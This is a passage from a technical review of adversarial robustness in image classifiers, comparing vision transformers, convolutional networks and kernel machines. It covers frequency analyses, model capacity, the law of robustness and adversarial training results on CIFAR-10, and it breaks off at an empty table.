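The most common explanation for the differences on ImageNet concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, such as shading and large shapes, and high frequencies represent changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture and sharp edges. If a classifier relies on high frequencies, an attacker can alter the features it uses by adding fine patterns that people hardly notice.

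Shao and colleagues tested this by making PGD perturbations and then deleting some of their frequencies. These are their ImageNet results with a budget of 0.01 before filtering:

| ImageNet model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
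| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

ViT-B/16 was slightly less robust than the ResNet to low-frequency perturbations. It was more robust only to high-frequency ones, and this advantage disappeared when the transformer took its input from a ResNet instead of raw patches. Shao and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers learn edges and lines that help with clean images but are easy to disturb.

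The low-pass filter kept 32×32 of the 224×224 frequency components, about 2%, while the high-pass filter kept 192×192, about 73%. High-frequency perturbations may therefore do more damage because the high-pass filter leaves more of the attack. PGD also generated the attack before the filtering. If it puts more of its perturbation into low frequencies when it attacks a transformer, a high-pass filter removes more of that attack. Running PGD within each frequency band would better test how vulnerable each model is in that band.

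Benz and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering clean ImageNet images instead. Convolutional networks lost accuracy faster when the high frequencies were missing, and transformers lost it faster when the low frequencies were missing. The Mixers behaved more like the convolutional networks in this test but were clearly more robust than the ResNets at 0.3/255, so reliance on high frequencies cannot be the full explanation.

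Aldahdooh and colleagues found that, in their ImageNet examples, perturbations against ResNets were concentrated in low frequencies, while those against transformers were spread over the whole spectrum. They argue that a model is more robust when the attack has to change a wider range of frequencies. Their account is hard to reconcile with that of Shao and colleagues, in which high frequencies cause most of the damage to convolutional networks. Their own defence tests fit Shao and colleagues' account better, because smoothing and JPEG compression, which mainly remove high frequencies, did not help plain transformers.

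In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. They then passed the attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. At low frequencies, the convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As higher frequencies were added, their accuracy on attacked images first rose to about 40%, because the images became clearer, and then fell to 0% as more of the perturbation got through. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies, and their accuracy also fell to 0% on the full attacked images. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with AutoAttack and other attacks.

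On CIFAR-10, transformers and convolutional networks are vulnerable to perturbations at different frequencies, but both fail completely at the usual perturbation budget. Enlarging the images could explain part of the difference in frequency. The transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) were designed for larger images, and a 32×32 image smoothly enlarged to 224×224 has all its detail in the lowest seventh of the available frequencies. If the filter was applied after enlargement, attacks on transformers would appear to act at lower frequencies for that reason alone.

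### What happens when the training is more equal

Many early comparisons set a large transformer with extensive pretraining against a smaller ResNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to make the comparison fair on ImageNet. They used ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer designed to train without extra data. Under ordinary training, they equalised some of the choices but not all:

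| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 25 million | about 22 million |
| Training data | ImageNet only | ImageNet only |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 100 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | three tenfold drops | smooth cosine decline |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAug, MixUp, CutMix |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |
| Clean accuracy | 76.9% | 76.8% |
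| AutoAttack, budget 0.001 | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| AutoAttack, budget 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With perturbations of up to a quarter of a grey level, the transformer's remaining advantage was 4.3 points, but the models still differed in optimiser, augmentation and activation function. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, which used the same perturbation limit, a version of DeiT-S kept 43.1% accuracy, about 30 points more than ResNet50-32x4d. That version had also learned from a convolutional network's predictions, and the standard DeiT recipe runs for 300 passes through the training data with further augmentation that Bai and colleagues removed. The architecture is nearly the same in both comparisons, so most of the 30-point gap probably comes from differences in training.

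Bai and colleagues' clearest evidence for the effect of augmentation comes from a different kind of attack, which pastes textured patches over up to 10% of an ImageNet image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. When they trained the ResNet with the same three augmentations, it reached 48.6%. CutMix alone, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%. The attack's patches are easy to see, so the result may not hold for small perturbations. After adversarial training, the two architectures were also equally robust to AutoAttack when the ResNet used GELU.

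Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned models by arguing that a common training recipe can favour one architecture. Bai and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training support this concern, since each architecture did badly with the other's optimiser. Comparing separately tuned models is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, but it cannot show that attention or patches caused the difference in robustness, which is the claim Bai and colleagues dispute.

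Two papers make a similar case for modern convolutional networks, but for a different kind of robustness. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compares ConvNeXt with leading transformers on robustness to shifts in the data and the reliability of their confidence, and finds no clear winner. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that convolutional networks became at least as robust as transformers to unfamiliar kinds of images when given patch inputs, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Both results weaken the case that attention is the source of robustness in general. Neither paper measures the distance to an adversarial perturbation, and ConvNeXt's poor result under AutoAttack shows that a network can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other.

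Mondal and Jagtap's review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that transformers are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as convolutional networks but fail in different ways. It cites frequency-based attacks by Kim and colleagues, which separate the strength of each wave in an image from its phase, or position. Changes in phase fooled transformers more easily than they fooled ResNets. The review also credits frequency-aware adversarial training with raising transformers' accuracy under AutoAttack to 59.8%, compared with 16.7% for convolutional networks. But Shao and colleagues' table gives 59.8% for a transformer with sharpness-aware training and no adversarial training, and only at a budget of 0.001.

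### Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10

Mahmood and colleagues' results apply to transformers pretrained on millions of extra images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The same is probably true of Chen and colleagues' results, since researchers usually pretrain base-size transformers of this kind. A transformer trained from scratch on 50,000 images could behave differently.

One difference is patch size. Wu's CIFAR-10 transformer uses 4×4 patches at the original resolution, so each patch covers fine detail that a 16×16 patch of an enlarged image does not separate. If coarse patches cause the plain transformers' advantage on ImageNet, small transformers might lose it, as Swin did. Swin's result is weak evidence for this, because Swin also restricts attention to local windows.

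Augmentation can also affect the comparison. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S overfitted when trained on ImageNet without strong augmentation, and CIFAR-10 has about one twenty-sixth as many training images. Wu's transformer needed heavy augmentation on CIFAR-10, so a fair comparison would have to train the ResNet with the same augmentation.

Perturbation budgets from ImageNet do not apply to small images, because the number of pixels and the difficulty of the task both affect the distance to the decision boundary. A useful test would be to train vision transformers and convolutional networks from scratch on the same augmented CIFAR-10 images and attack them at the original resolution, starting with budgets well below 8/255, where the models still classify some attacked images correctly.

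## Model capacity: depth, width and parameter count

A model's capacity is the complexity of the functions it can represent. Researchers usually approximate it by depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters or units in a layer) or parameter count. Size has no consistent effect on robustness after ordinary training, but adversarial training can fail completely if the network is too small.

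### One, two and three layers

Fawzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each layer had 50 filters of 5×5 pixels, followed by ReLU units and pooling, and each network ended with a fully connected layer. They stopped training early where necessary so that every network had an error of about 35%, which kept accuracy from confounding the comparison. They then estimated boundary distances with DeepFool and divided each by the $\ell_2$ norm of the image.

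Adding a second layer increased the distance significantly, but adding a third made little difference. In one-layer networks, changing the number of filters had barely any effect.

Parameter count cannot explain the gain from the second layer. The table gives approximate counts, assuming that the convolutions keep the grid the same size, each pooling step halves it, and the fully connected layer computes the class scores directly.

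| Layers | Parameters | Image region behind each final value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132,000 | 7×7 pixels |
| 2 | 98,000 | 19×19 pixels |
| 3 | 137,000 | up to the whole image |

On these assumptions, adding the second layer reduces the parameter count by a quarter, because the extra pooling shrinks the fully connected layer. Doubling the filters in the one-layer network would double its parameters, but each filter would still cover the same area of the image. Depth may therefore have helped by letting the network use larger shapes.

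Early stopping could also have contributed. The deeper networks probably needed it most, and stopping early may itself keep the boundary further from the images. An error of 35% is far above the 5% to 10% of standard networks today, so the result may not carry over to them. The paper's only evidence from deep networks comes from ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the same average distance to the boundary there, 0.3% of the image's norm.

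### More random features

Random-feature classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change the number of features and leave the rest of the design alone. Yadav and colleagues trained them with 10,000 to 60,000 features on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. With a Gaussian kernel, clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of features for both training losses and under both PGD and SPSA. One classifier with 50,000 features kept 42.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 50.7% for the exact Gaussian SVM.

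A likely reason is that too few features approximate the kernel's slope badly. With $m$ features, the approximate similarity between two distant images is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 features. The error in its gradient has a component for each of the $d$ pixels, and its length is about

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

For 784 pixels and 10,000 features, this is $0.28/\sigma$, nearly half the exact Gaussian kernel's maximum slope ($0.61/\sigma$). With 60,000 features it falls to $0.11/\sigma$. Using too few features therefore adds a random slope that has little effect on clean images but that an attacker can exploit. The calculation covers the similarity to a single training image, whereas a trained classifier combines many such similarities, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

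The same reasoning does not hold for the Laplacian kernel, because its random frequencies have no finite variance. Drawing more of them also makes an extreme frequency more likely. Yadav and colleagues found that with the square loss, adding features raised the clean accuracy of Laplacian classifiers, but their robust accuracy varied erratically. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy rose under both attacks, though gradient masking makes it uncertain how robust the classifiers are. On KMNIST at 8/255, a Laplacian classifier with 50,000 features had an accuracy of 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA.

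### A theorem that points the other way

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that extra random features can reduce robustness. They studied a two-layer network with random, fixed weights in the first layer, so that training sets only the $N$ weights of the second. Their theorem gives the exact limit of the model's error under attack, on these assumptions:

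- Each input consists of $d$ independent standard normal values.
- The correct output is a linear function of the input, with a weight vector of norm 1, plus normal noise.
- The first-layer weight vectors are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and the units are ReLUs shifted to have mean zero.
- The model undergoes adversarial training with squared error and an $\ell_2$ budget, and faces the same budget in testing.
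- The number of features $N$, the number of training points $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow in fixed proportion.

They evaluated the formula with three training points per dimension. Without an attacker, the error was lowest with as many features as possible. With a weak attacker and no label noise, the best number of features was finite but larger than $n$. With an attack budget of 1 or more, adding features first raised the error and then lowered it, but never below the error of a model that always outputs zero.

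A budget of 1 is hard to compare with image classification. It lets the attacker change the true linear function's output by 1, which is one standard deviation, while the correct answer stays fixed. If the noise has variance 0.5, the true function has an expected squared error of about 2.6 under attack, which is worse than the 1.5 from always answering zero. The usual budgets in image classification are small enough that a person would still give the perturbed image its original label, so the theorem's results for weak attackers are more relevant.

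Yadav and colleagues write that their experiments call into question whether this theorem holds in practice, and suggest that it is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features. However, they used ordinary training, whereas the theorem concerns adversarial training. They also used at most 60,000 features on datasets with 60,000 training images, so they hardly tested models with more features than training points. The theorem can also predict harm when there are fewer features than training points, for example at a budget of 0.1 with 100 training points per dimension. Adversarially training the same classifiers with well over 60,000 features would test the theorem more directly.

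### Size and adversarial training

Adversarial training requires a network to give the right label everywhere within the perturbation budget around each training image, while ordinary training requires it only at the image itself. This can require a more complicated decision boundary, so a network with enough capacity for ordinary training may have too little for adversarial training.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from the 2017 chart that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, then rose more slowly to about 95% at 3 million. A model that gives every image the same label also gets about 10%, so adversarial training had essentially failed below 200,000 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke add that later experiments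 consistently found large gains in robustness from larger networks, beyond the usual gains in clean accuracy.

However, according to Hassani and Javanmard, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that wider networks were more accurate on clean images but often had lower perturbation stability, which could reduce their overall robustness.

A wider network can still have higher robust accuracy than a narrower one if it classifies enough additional clean images correctly, so a width study needs to report clean accuracy as well.

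### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small input perturbations. For a score $f$, it is the smallest $L$ such that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

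for every pair of inputs. As with the kernel bounds, the boundary distance is then at least $|f(x)|/L$.

Suppose the labels have a random part with variance $s^2$. A model that predicts everything except this noise has a mean squared error of about $s^2$. To bring the training error down to $s^2 - a$, it has to fit some of the noise as well. Bubeck and Sellke show that any such model with $p$ parameters, trained on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, very probably satisfies

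$$L \gtrsim \frac{a}{s} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. A Lipschitz constant of about 1 therefore requires about $nd$ parameters, although $n$ parameters may be enough to fit the data without smoothness.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that small changes in them produce limited changes in the function. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data:

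$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2 e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property when scaled to a typical norm of about 1.

The main step of the proof bounds the chance that any function in the family fits random labels of +1 or −1. Isoperimetry keeps most values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ close together, so the function cannot be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function is near it is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless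 $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough. In their example, they place a smooth bump on every training point and give it that point's label, much like a kernel machine. Storing the points and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

### CIFAR-10 with 36.5 million parameters

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, roughly a quarter of that. Without the constant, the logarithms and the factor $a/s$, the bound on its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{154/36.5}$, or about 2.

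That does not rule out robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. Pixel values on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. After rescaling the images so that their typical distance from the average image is 1, a change of 8/255 in every original pixel value has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.125. A classifier with scores of 1 and −1 would withstand every such perturbation if its Lipschitz constant were at most 8. For a constant of 8, the same rough formula requires only $154/8^2 \approx 2.4$ million parameters.

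The number of pixels may also overstate the dimension, because natural images fill only a small part of pixel space. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and use values between 15 and 150 for MNIST. With an effective dimension of 150, $nd$ for CIFAR-10 would be 7.5 million, and the network would have almost five times as many parameters as the law requires.

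Having enough parameters does not make a network robust, because the theorem only limits how smooth a fitted function can be and does not guarantee that training finds a smooth one. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the WideResNet has a parameter count not far below $nd$, which is 47 million, but it did worse under attack than the much smaller LeNet.

The law also concerns training error and the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while experiments measure accuracy on attacked test images. A model can avoid the bound by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training early for this reason. Hassani and Javanmard doubt that a robust model should fit the training data perfectly, since a smaller model with some training errors may be smoother.

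Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the MNIST experiments, and the numbers match only loosely. With their effective dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while the adversarially trained networks did well with 200,000 to 3 million. They call the discussion highly speculative, partly because the theorem uses the $\ell_2$ norm and the experiments used $\ell_\infty$.

The factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this assumption and get a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10 and the WideResNet, the bound is about 0.04, which is too low to be a useful constraint.

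Other extensions bring the law closer to ordinary classifiers. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs, such as ten class scores, and to training points that are not independent. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work by Das and colleagues that extends the law from squared error to common classification losses.

The theory does not clearly favour depth or width. For a network with $D$ layers, Bubeck and Sellke first derive a lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. Going from 7 layers to 28 with the same number of parameters would halve this bound, but a weaker lower bound does not show that the deeper network is smoother. The dependence on depth also nearly disappears if training limits the product of the layers' norms, as many regularisation methods are designed to do.

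### Comparing an SVM with a network

An SVM cannot be ranked against a network by parameter count, because it is unclear which stored numbers to count. A two-class Gaussian SVM with 5,000 support vectors on MNIST has 5,000 learned weights but also stores the vectors' 3.9 million pixel values. A ten-class random-feature classifier with 50,000 features has 500,000 trained weights and 39 million fixed random frequencies. Depending on which numbers are counted, either model can look small or large next to a convolutional network.

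Even if there were an agreed way to count an SVM's parameters, the count would not reflect much of the model's capacity. A narrower kernel lets the boundary bend around single images, and a stronger regularization penalty makes the boundary smoother, but neither changes the number of parameters.

The input gradient has the same meaning in every model family, but its norm has to be scaled by the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Dividing this lead by the norm of its gradient estimates the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary, as in DeepFool's first step. A model with a lead of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 has an estimated distance of 0.5. A model with a lead of 20 and a gradient norm of 20 has an estimated distance of 1, although its gradient is five times as large. The estimate is exact for a linear SVM but can be far too high for an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel.

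Dividing the score gap by its Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed distance instead of an estimate. The constant is $\lVert w \rVert_2$ for a linear SVM and at most $\lVert f \rVert / \sigma$ for a Gaussian kernel machine. For a plain ReLU network, it is at most the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors. Ten layers that can each double a vector's length give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far smaller because the layers need not stretch the same directions most. For a transformer, the bound also depends on how large the patch vectors can become, since a change in attention weights has more effect when the values differ more. A kernel machine can therefore have a better guarantee than a network merely because its Lipschitz bound is tighter.

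## Training procedure and training data

On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, adversarial training had raised the robust accuracy of residual networks from almost nothing to 47% by 2018, and by 2025 the best published result was about 75%. Much of the later gain came from artificial training images, larger networks and longer training. Residual networks and transformers trained in nearly the same way differed by less than two points.

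### An exact formula for linear classifiers

Adversarial training normally has to search for the worst perturbation of each training image. For a linear classifier, the reasoning behind the boundary-distance formulas makes the search unnecessary. Call the label times the score, $y\,g(x)$, an image's score margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $y\,w \cdot \delta$, and Hölder's inequality limits the size of that change for any norm:

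$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert_q \, \lVert \delta \rVert_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Some perturbation always reaches the limit, so the worst case is

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta) = y\,g(x) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_q$$

The attack lowers the score margin of every image by the same amount, the budget $\epsilon$ times the dual norm $\lVert w \rVert_q$. If the loss $\ell$ falls as the score margin grows, adversarial training minimises $\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\,g(x_i) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_q\big)$, which requires hardly any more computation than ordinary training.

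For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the formula shows which pixels to ignore. Suppose a pixel's average value is $a$ above the midpoint in one class and $a$ below it in the other. If its weight $v$ has the right sign, the pixel adds $|v|a$ to the average score margin and the attacker subtracts $|v|\epsilon$, so the pixel is worth using under attack only if $a$ exceeds $\epsilon$. But hundreds of pixels with small differences can together be very informative on clean images, where their noise averages out, so ignoring them can lower clean accuracy.

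### Why robust training can need more images

The same formula helps to explain a result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which studies artificial images with $d$ values each. The average image is $\theta$ in one class and $-\theta$ in the other, and every value has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The norm of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1. Even when $\sigma$ is as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier's weights are that image multiplied by its label.

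Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, as on CIFAR-10, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 3$. With weights from one training image, the score margins of new images average about 3,070 with a standard deviation of about 530, so errors on clean images are extremely rare. But the weights also contain that image's noise, which raises $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to about 7,760. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.5 can therefore lower the margin by 3,880, which leaves a robust accuracy of only about 6%. Averaging ten training images cancels much of the noise and reduces $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to about 3,510. The attacker can then lower the margin by 1,755, and nearly every image is still classified correctly.

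Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of images needed for robustness grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer images, no learning algorithm can do much better under attack, on average, than a classifier that always gives the same label. The theorem applies to every model family, so in this setting a better architecture cannot make up for too little data.

In the researchers' other artificial dataset, the choice of classifier does affect how many training images robustness requires. Each value is 1 or −1, and random flips take the place of Gaussian noise. A linear classifier again needs many images to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of 1 and −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST is similar because nearly all its pixels are black or white. When the researchers added a rounding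 layer to an MNIST network, it came close to the best robust accuracy then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. High robustness on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence that the same defence would work on photographs.

Their results with adversarially trained networks were consistent with this. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. The attack budget was apparently 8/255, the largest they tested on CIFAR-10. The network's clean accuracy was about 87%. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. On SVHN, adding training images kept improving robust accuracy well after clean accuracy had levelled off.

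### Penalising the slope of a kernel machine

The slope of a kernel machine changes from one image to the next, so the linear formula does not apply exactly. Yadav and colleagues use it as an approximation. If $f$ is the score and $\ell$ the loss for an image's correct label, a small perturbation gives

$$\ell(f(x+\delta)) \approx \ell(f(x)) + \ell'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

By Hölder's inequality, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise this by at most $\epsilon\,|\ell'(f(x))|\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1$. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, so they replace $|\ell'|$ with 1 and solve

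$$\min_f \sum_i \Big[\ell_i(f(x_i)) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_1\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$$

This problem is convex for two classes. Its solution has an extra term for each training image:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \Big[\alpha_i\,k(x, x_i) + \beta_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} k(x, x_i)\Big]$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ work as in an ordinary kernel machine. Each $\beta_i$ contains one number per pixel and lets training adjust the score's slope around image $i$ as well as its value.

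With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels and ten classes, an ordinary kernel machine has 600,000 weights, while the general form of the new one has 471 million. Yadav and colleagues prove that a solution of the problem before they replace $|\ell'|$ needs only about 48 million, because the ten slope vectors at each image can all be multiples of a single vector. Imposing this makes the ten-class problem non-convex, and the algorithm has to return to the allowed form after every pass or two through the data. The extra work makes training very slow on Fashion-MNIST:

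| Ten-class model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | about 300 s | about 900 s |
| LeNet | about 240 s | about 720 s |
| Gaussian logistic regression | about 30 s | about 86,000 s |

Adversarial training tripled the networks' training time but increased the kernel machine's by a factor of nearly 2,900, to about 24 hours on one GPU. With only two classes, it increased the kernel machine's training time from 5 to about 900 seconds.

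On KMNIST, adversarial training raised the kernel machine's accuracy at 20/255 by at most nine points, a modest gain given its drawbacks. The adversarially trained model had 88.4% accuracy on clean images and 82.4% at 20/255. With ordinary training, the same kind of model had 73.4% accuracy at 40/255, so its accuracy at 20/255 must have been at least that high. The adversarially trained kernel machine also needed the largest perturbations, image by image, of all the models that Yadav and colleagues compared on the three greyscale datasets, but it had the lowest clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

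Replacing $|\ell'|$ with 1 may be one reason for the low clean accuracy. When the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin, the true slope of the loss is close to zero, so the attacker gains little, but the penalty still flattens the score around that image.

The approximation is also doubtful at the budgets they used, because it uses only the slope at the training image, and the slope of a Gaussian kernel can change completely over the distances those budgets allow. On KMNIST, they trained for a budget of 16/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.76, almost the kernel width of 2. On QMNIST, they used 24/255, which allows up to 2.64. The method also needs a twice-differentiable kernel, which excludes the Laplacian kernel, whose results under ordinary training are comparatively well supported.

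Under $\ell_2$ attacks, a Laplacian machine with ordinary training did about as well as a fully connected network and a LeNet adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The Laplacian machine took 30 seconds to train, while $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training of LeNet took 12 minutes. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on KMNIST at 40/255, however, LeNet did worse than Laplacian ridge regression before adversarial training and much better afterward.

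### CIFAR-10: from 47% to 74%

For residual networks, the leading results after 2018 came mostly from a version of adversarial training called TRADES, which trains on clean and perturbed images together. It minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the clean one. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on keeping the prediction stable and less on classifying the clean image correctly.

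The other big change was that researchers trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic images, and added millions of generated images to the training set. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the main results, including those of Gowal and colleagues (2021), Pang and colleagues (2022), and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). Peng and colleagues then redesigned the residual network in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2024. All figures are at 8/255 under AutoAttack. WRN stands for WideResNet.

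| Method | Network | Generated images | Passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 88.6% | 63.7% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
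| | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Several rows differ in only one or two respects, so comparing them gives a rough idea of where the gains came from. WRN-70-16 has over seven times as many parameters as the smaller network, and its robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher with Pang and colleagues' method and 2.7 points higher with Gowal and colleagues'.

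Better generated images raised accuracy further. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 on half as many generated images as Gowal and colleagues, with the same batch size and number of passes, but used a better diffusion model to generate them. Clean and robust accuracy were both about 4.5 points higher, though other details of the training may account for some of the gain. Peng and colleagues' redesign of the network added only 0.4 points to robust accuracy.

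Bartoldson and colleagues scored three points higher than Wang, Pang and colleagues, but this gain cannot be divided among its causes in the same way. They used a somewhat larger network, five times as many passes and six times as many generated images. Their generated images also resembled real ones more closely, with a Fréchet inception distance of 1.65 instead of 1.82 (lower is better).

The table does not isolate the effect of the loss. The jump from 47% in 2018 to more than 60% also involved generated images and different networks, and the 2018 figure was measured with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues did vary $\beta$ for one transformer. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% but changed robust accuracy little, keeping it between 70.7% and 71.3%.

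The later gains from generated images also cast doubt on the suggestion that CIFAR-10 itself was too small. If the diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as is usual in this work, it added no new photographs, and any limit that the dataset's size sets for every learning algorithm would also apply to methods that train an image generator first. The gains would then mean that earlier methods had not used all the information in those images.

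### Transformers with the same generated images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. WideResNets long ranked highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while transformers led on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues report that robust transformers trained earlier by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal had not matched WideResNets on small images. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers needed more data, so they trained standard ones on the 50 million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated.

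Their transformers use patches of only 2×2 pixels, so a CIFAR image becomes 256 patches. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and ViT-L/2 has 302 million, compared with 267 million for WRN-70-16. To measure the effect of the generated images, they trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 passes with different mixtures and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
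| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture, while training on real images alone did by far the worst. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting. Without generated images, a transformer is trained on each real photograph 1,000 times over 1,000 passes. They did not train a WideResNet without generated images, so the experiment does not show whether transformers depend on them more than WideResNets do.

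The most closely matched models from the different families were trained on the same 50 million images for 2,000 passes with a batch size of 1,024. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of each model's initially correct classifications that remained correct under AutoAttack.

| Test | Network | Clean | Robust | Correct images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
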